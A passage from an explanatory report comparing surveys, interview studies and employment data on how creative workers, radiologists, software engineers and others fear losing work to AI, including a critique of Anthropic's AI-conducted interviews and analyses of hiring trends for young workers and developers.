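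Authors often object to the missing permission and payment more than to the training itself. Publishers Weekly reports a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers. Most did not necessarily oppose the use of their work to train AI if they had given permission (91%) and received fair pay (96%). In the same survey, 77% did not know whether AI companies had used their work, so a much smaller share of them than of the novelists could have been sure. Novelists may find it easier to check, since pirated collections list whole books by title.

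Illustrators have a similar complaint, but in their case the copying is visible. A report by British creative industry bodies, covered in Publishers Weekly, describes how the children's illustrator Chris Haughton got an image generator to make a squirrel in his own style. One training dataset contained the cover of his book *A Bit Lost* 88 times.

In January 2024, the Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors, and about 800 responded, according to Barone in *Society of Authors*. The European Writers’ Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators had lost work to generative AI. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that AI had reduced the income of 43% of the translators, and that 77% expected it to harm their future income. At least 7% of the translators had therefore lost income without losing work, presumably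 because clients paid less for the same job. These percentages are rough, since translators were only part of a small, self-selected sample.

Translators can lose work to AI before they think it is any good. In October 2023, CEATL (2024), the European council of literary translators' associations, surveyed about 1,500 translators, and about 70% found AI hardly or not at all useful for their work. Only about 10% had ever been asked to correct a machine translation. Three months later, more than a third of the Society of Authors' translators reported losing work. The surveys covered different people, but the results are consistent with clients deciding that AI was good enough when translators did not. If so, many translators feared the mistake that the commenter in Greif's survey described, where someone loses work because the person paying for it overestimates AI.

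More recent polls of language workers are less gloomy, perhaps because they cover more than literary translation. Hebblethwaite (2026), in *Work Prospects for Linguists*, reports a quick poll by the Chartered Institute of Linguists in which 42% were pessimistic about their work in 2026 and most were optimistic or neutral. The institute asked about work prospects for one year, whatever the cause, whereas the Society of Authors asked about AI's effect on future income, with no time limit. A translator with loyal clients could easily be calm about 2026 and still worry about AI's effect on their income later.

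Photographers report the most lost work. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers. About 600 of its roughly 3,000 members answered, and 58% of them had lost work to AI. Their income still rose by 10% in a year, perhaps because some lost small jobs but earned more from large ones, and those whose income collapsed may have left the association. Members also showed 46% fewer photos publicly on their websites, most likely, the association thinks, because they feared that companies would take them to train AI.

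### Whether people who have lost work put income first

Compared across groups, the published figures roughly fit the expectation that people who are already losing commissions worry most about their income, while people with secure posts worry most about misuse.

| Group | Nearest figure for their own work | Nearest figure for others' use of AI | Whom that use harms most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
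| AI researchers, 2024 | 7.1% named jobs in general | Nearly 25% named malicious, improper or excessive use | Mostly other people |
| UK journalists, 2024 | 62% saw a large threat to journalism | 57% were extremely concerned about accuracy | Readers, then news outlets |
| US psychologists, 2026 | 24% thought patients would one day prefer chatbots | 97% thought chatbots may reinforce harmful behaviour or delusions | Patients |
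| UK novelists, 2025 | 85% expected lower income | 59% knew of unlicensed training on their work | The novelists |
| UK photographers, reported in 2026 | 58% had lost work | 46% fewer photos on public view | The photographers |

But none of these surveys asked people to choose between their own income and harm from misuse, and each organisation asked about what mattered to it. The Society of Authors, which campaigns for writers' pay, asked about lost commissions. The American Psychological Association, which published its results alongside a guide to using chatbots safely, asked about harm to patients. If the two had swapped questionnaires, psychologists might have appeared preoccupied with fees and translators with readers' safety. O'Donovan and colleagues make the same point about forecasts of extinction.

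Comparisons within one profession avoid part of this problem, because everyone answers the same questions. Among journalists, those with the most authority, who probably have the most secure posts, were less likely to see a large threat, but they were not noticeably more concerned about ethics. These results support only half of the expected pattern, since security seems to reduce fear without making people worry more about misuse. However, seniority is only a proxy for security, and senior journalists also tend to be the ones who bring AI into newsrooms, which gives them another reason to be hopeful about it.

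People can also fear AI without having lost work to it. At least 46% of the novelists expected AI to reduce their income although it had not yet done so (85% minus 39%), as did at least 34% of the translators (77% minus 43%). These minimums assume that everyone who had already lost income expected to lose more. Even so, the 46% make up more than half of the worried novelists. Some of them may be worried because they have watched colleagues lose work.

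For creative workers, fear for income and worry about misuse are also hard to rank because they are often about the same event, as when a publisher replaces an illustrator with an image generator trained on her pictures without permission. For photographers, the two concerns can conflict. A photographer who removes pictures from her website protects them from being copied but makes it harder for clients to find her. If the association is right about why members removed their pictures, many accepted a risk to their income to prevent misuse, so income did not always come first. Some may simply have moved their pictures to social media.

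A proper test would ask the same people both questions. The Society of Authors could ask its translators and illustrators to name their single greatest worry about AI, then compare those who have lost commissions with those who have not. It should also include salaried translators, since almost everyone in these surveys of creative workers is paid by the job. Interviewers, some of which are now AI systems, can also ask an illustrator whether she would still object to AI training if she had all the work she wanted.

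## Interview studies

Interviews reach far fewer people than surveys do, but they let researchers hear which worries people raise unprompted and ask why. They also reveal contradictions that survey ratings hide. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) quotes an architect at a Danish software company who complained that AI was "taking away all the fun parts" and had left him "just a prompt monkey", but who was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" when he needed a prototype. Asked to rate AI from 1 to 5, he might well have chosen 3, the same as a colleague with no opinion.

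Interviews also show differences that a survey with a single box for job loss would miss. Four of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* brought up job losses. Two expected AI to speed up reading, so that "departments might need fewer radiologists overall". The other two thought AI could replace people outright, but only if it improved enormously.

### From transcripts to themes

The 21 interviews at the Danish company filled about 290 pages. Researchers usually reduce such material by *thematic coding*, in which they mark each relevant passage with a short label, or code, often in the speaker's own words. They compare codes across interviews, merge those that mean the same thing into a list called a codebook, and group the codes into broader themes. One engineer asked of AI-written code, "Can I stand behind it?", and Alami and colleagues filed the remark under "accountability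 anxiety".

Another reader might have filed it under fear of being fired, so careful teams use more than one coder. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of automated interviewing, two analysts separately coded the same three transcripts, agreed on a codebook, and then divided the other twelve and reviewed each other's codes. Some researchers measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

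$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 55 of 100 interviewees "anxious", and they agree about 85 people. They would agree by chance on 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 of the cases, so kappa is 0.345/0.495, or about 0.70. That usually counts as good agreement, even though the coders disagree about 15 people.

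Eighteen interviews are too few to give a reliable rate. Four in 18 is 22%, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The researchers instead invited 23 radiologists at two university hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich, and all 18 who agreed had already worked with AI.

Another problem is how to interpret what the radiologists left out. The interviews lasted about half an hour, and their five planned subjects were the user, the system, its developer, ethics and patients. The 14 radiologists who did not mention job losses may have been unafraid, or they may have spent the time on other things, whereas a survey respondent who answers "no" has at least addressed the question. The researchers therefore report their counts for description only.

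### Radiologists' other worries

Eleven of the 18 radiologists (61%) had a positive general attitude to AI, five had mixed feelings and two did not say. Many followed a positive remark immediately with one about AI's future potential, so some of this approval was for tools that did not exist yet.

More interviewees worried about relying on AI too much than about losing jobs to it. Seven mentioned this risk, especially when radiologists are short of time or screening scans that mostly show nothing wrong. Two feared that residents who always train with AI would never develop their own sense of what looks abnormal. One instead expected to be more alert, to catch the system's mistakes.

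Sixteen of the radiologists also said that the institution behind a system affected their trust in it, and they generally preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Fifteen wanted a human to keep the final say. Several objected to AI results going straight to patients without a radiologist's review, which is a worry about careless use by hospitals. Eight mentioned patients' privacy.

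Half of the 18 interviewees were willing to take full responsibility for errors made with AI, while most radiologists in the Turkish survey wanted software developers to be legally responsible. Perhaps people accept responsibility more easily when they expect to make the final decision. Accepting it may also make a better impression in an interview than on an anonymous form.

*Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with interviews in Singapore. All 17 people surveyed worked in the same department and had read at least 500 mammograms with AI, and 13 of them were still residents. The ten interviewees came from all three of the country's public health-care groups.

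Thirteen of the 17 (76.5%) rejected the replacement of radiologists by AI. The article reports in one passage that they think AI "should not" replace radiologists entirely, and in another that it "cannot". A radiologist who believes AI cannot do her job has little reason to fear displacement, but one who believes only that it should not may be very afraid that it will.

The other answers suggest that most interviewees doubted AI's ability, with 12 of the 17 rating it worse at diagnosis than a human radiologist. However, they were judging the software of 2023, and one thought replacement "possible in the future". Goh and colleagues cite a Swedish trial in which AI-assisted screening found as many cancers as the standard two readers, with a smaller reading workload. If the interviewees' confidence about their jobs rests on AI's weaknesses, it could fade as AI improves.

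One radiologist, P7, worried that relying too much on AI might erode confidence in their own judgement, but liked it for speeding up routine work and leaving more time for "reading advanced scans". Goh and colleagues put two other interviewees, P4 and P5, under a heading that combines fear of over-reliance with doubts about vendors.

The article also lists two radiologists, P2 and P8, under a theme of fear and uncertainty about AI replacing humans, but neither sounds afraid in the remarks it quotes. P2 has not seen enough evidence that AI is accurate enough to replace people, and P8 is "quite happy" to use it as a "second sieve". They may have said more in the full interviews, but a reader who saw only the theme would think both were afraid.

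Many of the interviewees' complaints were unrelated to being replaced by AI. P9 said that when AI flagged a scan that looked normal, "I feel obliged to investigate more". Only seven of the 17 people surveyed thought AI reduced their workload. P10 predicted that AI companies would begin with a cheap deal and that "once you're reliant on it, they raise the price". When asked what would give radiologists confidence in AI, survey respondents rated tests on local patients 9.3 out of 10 and vendors' own analyses 5.8.

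### Lost craft, more checking and fewer lessons for juniors

Radiologists in these studies mostly saw AI as an assistant that left their central task alone, but many software engineers said it had taken over the part of the job they were proudest of. Alami and colleagues interviewed ten software engineers and 11 architects, testers and managers at a Danish company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it introduced AI tools. All ten engineers described a disruption of their professional identity and a loss of meaning or satisfaction. "Being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was," one said. Among the other 11 interviewees, one described a disruption of identity and two described a loss of meaning or satisfaction.

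Alami and colleagues warn that these counts do not support statistical comparisons between roles. The contrast is still large enough to take seriously, and a plausible explanation is that AI now writes code that engineers used to write. Nearly all the interviewees had worked in software for at least ten years. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that more experienced engineers perceive a larger difference between developing software with and without AI, so a sample of recent graduates might have described less loss.

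For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers, project managers and technology chiefs, who consistently said that checking code had partly replaced writing it. The researchers used the interviews to design a survey, which 109 people completed between April and August 2025. Of these, 76% said AI had sped up their work, but only 40% said it had made them more efficient at fixing bugs. One respondent said bug fixing now took longer because "you are not fixing your own code".

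Checking AI output is a heavier burden for people who have to answer for the result. An engineer at the Danish company said that he had to read AI output "line by line" because he was accountable for it. Another said that the work would go much faster without this responsibility. Neither was describing a fear of losing their job. The need for checking protects jobs as long as the law or a customer requires a person to sign off.

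Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) call this work "invisible oversight labor" because the usual measures of productivity leave it out. Their five-page paper, *At What Cost?*, argues for studying developers' well-being and presents no new interviews or data. They argue that managers who see AI produce code quickly will expect more features from fewer people, and that developers who ask AI for help instead of a colleague will find their work "faster, but lonelier". Both claims are plausible, and Anthropic (2025) provides evidence for the second. It interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together, while others said they now asked Claude most of the questions they used to ask colleagues.

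Juniors traditionally learned by asking such questions. Several senior engineers in the German interviews feared that juniors who rely on AI would never develop deep problem-solving skills and would depend on tools whose output they could not check. In *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026), five senior engineers in the United States helped choose a realistic debugging task. Ten juniors with at most a year of full-time experience then attempted it with an AI coding agent, and five other seniors reviewed their work, including their instructions to the AI.

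On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied too heavily on the agent or tried to correct its mistakes with little intuition. They also said they felt like impostors and had little sense of accomplishment. These results are worrying, but juniors have always lacked intuition, and no group did the same task without AI. The study therefore cannot show whether AI made these ten juniors worse at debugging or whether they struggled because they were inexperienced.

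Not all seniors think juniors are losing out. One senior engineer at Anthropic found it sad that juniors came with fewer questions, but added that they now got better answers and learned faster. Juniors may gain from this change while seniors lose something, since some seniors enjoy teaching.

### What 1,250 professionals told an AI interviewer

Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, tried to combine the detail of interviews with the scale of a survey. The company built a Claude-powered tool that conducts written interviews of 10 to 15 minutes and chooses follow-up questions as it goes. In a test published in December 2025, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms, all of whom had a main job other than crowdwork. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts by theme and estimated how common each theme was. A human researcher also worked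 with the interviewer model on the analysis.

| | General workforce | Creative professionals | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1,000 | 125 | 125 |
| Main attraction of AI | 86% said it saved them time | 97% said it saved them time | 91% wanted more help from it in their research |
| Fear about their own work | 55% anxious about AI's effect on their future, 41% secure | Present throughout the interviews, with no percentage given | Generally absent |
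| Other leading concern | 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI | 70% mentioned managing colleagues' judgement | Trust and reliability, the main barrier in 79% of interviews |

The 41% covers people who felt secure in their work and believed that human skills are irreplaceable. These are separate beliefs, since a nurse may be sure of her job because nurses are in short supply and still think a machine could do much of it. The 55% covers any anxiety about AI's impact on a person's future, including the fear of a duller job, so the two figures do not divide people by whether they fear losing their jobs. The 55% does include some clear cases of fear of job loss, such as an interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters and was already preparing to change trades.

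Most of the anxious people had some response in mind. A quarter of the anxious set limits on their use of AI, including a teacher who always wrote lesson plans without it, and another quarter changed their role by specialising or taking on extra duties. Only about one in seven of the anxious, or 8% of the general sample, had no clear plan. In the same sample, 65% were satisfied with the part AI played in their work, so many people evidently like what AI does for them now but distrust what it may do later.

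The stigma figure covers a different concern from fear of displacement or worry about misuse, because the interviewees were AI users who expected other people to think less of them for using it. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and explained, "I don't tell anyone my process". A salesperson said colleagues who spotted an AI-written email thought the sender was "too lazy" to write to them personally. Some stigma is therefore a worry about being suspected of careless use. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether colleagues do judge AI users more harshly.

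Stigma came up about as often among creative workers as in the general sample, but the creative workers' economic worries were more concrete. A voice actor said that some kinds of voice work, such as industrial recordings, had "essentially died". A composer feared that platforms would use their music libraries to generate endless cheap new music. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, though many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One musician said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that a tool had most of the control.

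Scientists worried much less about being replaced, because they did not trust AI with the central parts of research. A mathematician found that checking the output took as long as doing the work. A microbiologist described a bacterial strain whose cells had to reach particular colours before each step. People learned to recognise the colours by seeing them, since hardly anyone wrote the details down. The scientists' confidence, like that of the radiologists in Singapore, depended partly on what AI could not yet do. Models have become much better at research since 2025, so the mathematician might be less confident today. The microbiologist should be protected for longer, because the job involves working with physical material.

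### When the interviewer is an AI company's model

Anthropic sells the product its interviewees discussed, wrote the interview instructions, and supplied the model that conducted the interviews. This arrangement can distort the figures in several ways that a sample of 1,250 does not correct. It does not make the results false, and Anthropic would probably not have published that 55% were anxious if it were trying to flatter itself.

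The planning instructions included Anthropic's hypotheses about each group. If the interviewer asked people how their colleagues reacted to AI, 69% is the share who had something to say in reply, not the share who raised stigma unprompted. Anthropic published the transcripts, so someone could check this by counting how many people mentioned stigma before the interviewer did.

Coding by a model adds errors of its own. If the true share of anxious people is $t$, and the model correctly labels a share $s$ of them but also wrongly labels a share $f$ of everyone else, the published figure will be

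$$st + f(1 - t)$$

If the model catches 90% of anxious people ($s = 0.9$) and mislabels 20% of the others ($f = 0.2$), a published figure of 55% means a true share of 50%. Errors distort the figures for rare themes proportionally more. If the model catches 90% of cases and mislabels only 5% of everyone else, a published 8% means a true share of about 3.5%. Interviewing more people would not correct these errors. Human coders could estimate $s$ and $f$ by labelling a few hundred transcripts without seeing the model's labels, but Anthropic's post gives no such comparison. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which also used an AI interviewer, was more cautious and did not treat the codes the AI suggested as validated.

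People may also answer a machine differently. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that good interviewers draw on their own lives to build understanding and reflect on how their background affects what people tell them, and that a model can do neither. They were responding mainly to Anthropic's later study of nearly 81,000 people, in which the company did not disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* supports part of their case, finding that automated interviews subtly shift the interviewer's influence on the answers.

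Some people may be more candid with a machine. The fact-checker told Anthropic's AI interviewer about a habit they hid from everyone at work. Human interviewers have problems too. At the Danish company, the director of the AI programme helped recruit the interviewees and knew who they were, and Anthropic's engineers were interviewed by their own employer without anonymity. The best way to test whether the type of interviewer affects the answers would be to randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer, with the same guide, and compare how many bring up job loss.

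How candid people are also depends on who will read the transcript. Anthropic removed names before publishing, but Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Tianshi Li matched a quarter of 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned specific studies to a published paper, in some cases identifying the scientist. Anthropic replied that participants had known their answers would become public. That answers the complaint about consent, but people who know their answers will be published may be less willing to criticise their managers.

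Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interviews at 5 or more out of 7. Anthropic acknowledges that recruiting through crowdworking platforms may have favoured people with more experience of AI or more positive views of it. Such people would probably also like being interviewed by an AI.

Its figures on how people use AI suggest that self-descriptions should not be taken literally. In the interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In records of Claude use, the corresponding shares of tasks were 47% and 49%. The two groups were different, and some people may finish the work themselves after the chat ends, which could explain some of the gap. Still, people worried about replacement or colleagues' opinions have a reason to describe AI as a helper.

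### Safe in one's own job and worried about other people

An engineer at Anthropic told the company's researchers, "I fear for the junior devs", but in the same answer said they were "generally very optimistic about the trajectory of the profession". The engineer saw a risk that inexperienced colleagues would release faulty code, but expected them to learn from their mistakes and the safeguards to improve. Another engineer worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own skills. They minded losing skills mainly because they would become worse at checking AI's work, so their worry about deskilling was partly a worry about future careless use.

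A creative director in the Anthropic Interviewer study had gained from AI and was secure in their own work, but recognized that their use of it harmed others. "My gain is another creative's loss," the director said, referring to a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day.

Worries about managers are harder to separate from fear for one's job. A lead engineer at the Danish company said that people on his team were "scared to be pushed to produce poor quality", a worry they could have even if their jobs were guaranteed. A test manager at the same company also worried about managers, but her worry was about dismissal. The company measured each employee's progress with AI, and she thought that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect".

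In an interview study of 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, one pointed out that patients' data might go to "a distant server" and asked whether its use there would benefit the patients. Another, Interviewee 9, hoped that AI would take over routine measurements, which "helps us to refocus on the clinical part of radiology". The same radiologist feared that residents who trained with AI from the start would be like people who "never learn how to drive manually", and wanted the tools' development to be "free of commercial bias".

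## Fear compared with actual AI use and employment

Interviews can reveal why people fear losing their jobs, but not whether that fear is well founded. To check, researchers can compare it with how much of the work AI already does and how many people employers still hire to do it.

### Fear and exposure across occupations

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) makes the first comparison, using interviews in which 80,508 Claude users described their hopes and fears for AI. The interviewer did not ask directly for much of what the analysis needed, so Claude inferred it from the transcripts. It worked out people's occupations from passing remarks, and counted people as seeing a threat if they said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or probably would soon.

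The share who described such a threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure, the measure of how many of an occupation's tasks people already do with Claude. Between computer programmers, at 75%, and an occupation at 10%, the fitted line predicts a difference of

$$1.3 \times \frac{75 - 10}{10} = 8.45$$

points, or about eight more people in every hundred.

Combining the slope with another result gives an upper limit on the level of fear. People in the top quarter of exposure mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter. No occupation scores above 75%, so the two quarters differ by at most 75 points of exposure, which corresponds to about 10 points of fear on the line. If one share is three times the other and 10 points higher, the two are 15% and 5%, and a smaller difference in exposure would make both lower. So if the line fits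 these quarters well, at least 85% of people in the most exposed jobs described no threat to their own role, though some of them may have been afraid and talked about something else.

The line is a poor guide to any individual's fear. Suppose 12% of programmers and 4% of people in the less exposed occupation describe a threat. Two people picked at random, one from each occupation, will give the same answer 85% of the time, almost always that they see no threat. The line also can't predict how a programmer's fear changes when she gives more of her work to AI, because every programmer has the same exposure score. The programmers who delegate most could be the least afraid in their profession, and the line would look the same. Occupations also differ in pay, age and how often the news predicts they will disappear, and any of these could account for part of the slope.

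Claude's mistakes in reading the transcripts probably make the slope too shallow. If Claude caught 80% of the people who described a threat and wrongly counted 2% of the others, the published gap would be 78% of the true one, so the true gap would be about 11 points instead of 8.45. Wrong guesses about occupations would also tend to flatten the slope. But Claude might classify an ambiguous remark as a threat if a programmer made it and as small talk if a teacher did, because programmers are known to be highly exposed to AI. That would make the slope too steep. Human raters who could not see the occupations could check for this.

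Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to describe a threat to their jobs, although Claude could infer career stage for only about half of the sample. Among respondents who said who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. Junior workers have less reason to welcome AI if their employers respond to faster work by assigning more of it.

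### Fear and speed

Anthropic also compared fear with how much AI had changed the speed of people's work, which Claude rated from 1 (much slower) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much faster). The relationship was U-shaped, and among people whose work had not slowed down, fear rose steadily with the size of the speed-up. That makes sense, since people who finish their work much faster may wonder whether their employer will still need them as much.

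People whose work had become slower were also more likely to describe a threat. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but expected it to make work harder to find. Their fear depends on what clients do with AI, so it can rise even when they find the tool useless themselves, as many of the literary translators who lost commissions seem to have done. The group whose work had slowed was probably small. On a separate productivity rating, only 3% of respondents reported a negative or neutral effect, while 42% gave no clear indication.

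Interview length may also help explain the rising side of the U, because people who talk at length about work give Claude more chances to find both a large speed-up and a worry about the future. Comparing only interviews of similar length would show how much of the pattern this explains.

### Why daily users worry less

Everyone in that study used Claude. The Anthropic Public Record survey, which the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025, also included people who do not use AI. It had 51,993 American respondents aged 16 or over, weighted to match the population. Anthropic gave them a list of 20 possible harms from AI, asked which ones concerned them personally, and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

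Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI that leaves people unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). At least a quarter but fewer than half of people worried about each of the other 17 harms. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". AI researchers also mentioned harmful uses more often than loss of control.

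People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who did not use it at all (54% against 70%). Yet people in more exposed occupations worry more, even though they use AI most. Both findings can be true if daily users worry less than non-users within each kind of job. The invented figures below leave out occasional users but reproduce the published 54% and 70%.

| | Daily users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
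|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed jobs | 90 of 150 (60%) | 126 of 150 (84%) | 216 of 300 (72%) |
| Other jobs | 72 of 150 (48%) | 363 of 550 (66%) | 435 of 700 (62%) |
| All jobs | 162 of 300 (54%) | 489 of 700 (70%) | 651 of 1,000 (65%) |

In this example, people in exposed jobs are 10 points more worried than everyone else, and daily users are 16 points less worried than non-users. The first gap resembles one in the survey itself, where people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those who had at most finished high school. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the most exposed workers worry most, although education is only a rough measure of exposure.

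The two studies also measured different things. The interview result is a count of people who brought up a threat to their own role, while the Public Record respondents rated job loss in general.

There are several possible reasons why daily users worry less:

- Using AI may teach people its limits, or skills that make them harder to replace.
- People who are not afraid of AI may be more willing to use it.
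- Employers may give AI tools mainly to staff whose jobs are secure.
- People without a job cannot use AI at work, and they may worry more about finding one.

A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it records use and fear at the same time. Daily users were also 16 points less worried than non-users about dependence (46% against 62%), the same gap as for job loss. If using AI eased fear mainly by making workers harder to replace, the gap should be larger for job loss. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, and nearly two thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. A generally relaxed attitude to new technology would therefore explain much of the gap.

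Worry about dependence on AI can also be a poor guide to how much a person relies on it. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not. Those who worried may have been thinking of their children or students rather than themselves.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Fear and employment records match most closely among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than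 if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread displacement. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, as those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed than those in other jobs. A survey question about a threat to "your current job" therefore misses most of the people affected, who were never hired.

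It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference fell to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, adjusting for education may remove the effect of a weak market for graduates, or it may remove part of AI's own effect.

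In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), a public broadcaster's report on graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work, Brynjolfsson gives two reasons why young people suffer more. Employers tend to cut junior roles first in any contraction, and language models learn from written knowledge, which is also what new graduates mostly have to offer. The first reason would apply even without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the Apollo economist Slok traced the rise in young graduates' unemployment relative to the general population to around April 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

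Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public employment records to check whether earlier downturns had hurt young workers in the same way. In the recent period, the logarithm of young workers' employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere, a difference of −0.225. The corresponding difference for older workers was about −0.047. Subtracting it leaves a triple difference of −0.178, or about 16% lower relative employment for the young. The same calculation gives similar estimates for the 2001 recession and its aftermath (−0.168) and for 2008–09 (−0.193).

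Young workers in these industries fell behind by about as much in two earlier downturns that had nothing to do with generative AI. Employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in those downturns but did not fall this time, which fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experts. Meng and Chen nevertheless conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI, partly because a second public dataset gave −0.127 by one method and only −0.020 by another.

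Other researchers have found little effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive, but two years after ChatGPT's launch, earnings and hours had not measurably changed, and effects larger than 2% could be ruled out. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations had declined, but the firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline. This is the best evidence against AI as the cause of that decline, since it compares actual adopters with non-adopters instead of using scores for whole occupations. However, the estimates extend only to late 2024, before AI agents that can complete long tasks came into wide use.

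In its March 2026 study of exposure, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed US workers, although young people were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures can understate young people's difficulty finding work. Ozimek and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, point out that the figures count only people who are looking for work. If 10 of 100 graduates are looking for a job and the rest have one, unemployment is 10%. If 5 of the 10 then give up and go back to university, unemployment falls to 5 in 95, or about 5%, even though nobody has found a job.

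Early-career workers' fears have matched events in that exposed occupations have become harder to enter, though it remains unclear whether AI is to blame. Experienced employees have so far feared more job losses than the employment figures show. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that only 1% of US workers were laid off or discharged in October 2026, close to the lowest rate on record, and that finance and professional services accounted for much of the rise in vacancies. However, employment data from the last four years can't rule out job losses over the next ten.

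Some layoffs attributed to AI also feed the fear, whatever their real cause. The payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026 and cited AI. Critics, including Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff, suspected Block of using AI as an excuse (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*). Even if the critics are right, employees who read about this can reasonably fear that their own employer could cite AI to dismiss them.

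### Demand for software developers

Software jobs have the highest exposure, and the figures on demand for developers are mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings overall fell 7%. But developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

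Hiring has been weaker than job advertising. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. The number has fallen every year since. Worldwide, openings for engineers at technology companies grew by only 2.5% in the past year. Rachitsky infers that good engineers have become harder to find. Alternatively, AI may make advertisements so easy to write that employers post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason to prefer payroll data.

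Developers' fear has changed much less than hiring. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share who saw no threat to their current job fell by only four percentage points between 2024 and 2025, after hiring had already dropped sharply. Developers may have judged correctly that the early part of that drop had causes other than AI. AI could not have been the main cause in 2023, when the tools could do little more than complete short pieces of code. Developers who already had a job were also in less danger than applicants.

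The fear that senior engineers expressed for junior developers in interviews has a factual basis, since employers have advertised more jobs for experienced people and relatively few for beginners. The figures can't show whether companies have stopped needing juniors or only postponed hiring them. Exposed occupations in general have recovered somewhat. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) puts the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed US occupations at 29% in September 2026, down from 40% in July, although two months are too few to establish a trend.

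### Demand for radiologists

The number of radiologists has grown despite the fear that AI would replace them. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that between 2010 and 2025, a period that includes Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, US training positions in radiology rose by 33% and the number of practising radiologists rose by 12%. The American College of Radiology gives a larger rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, presumably because it counts radiologists differently, and adds that the volume of imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

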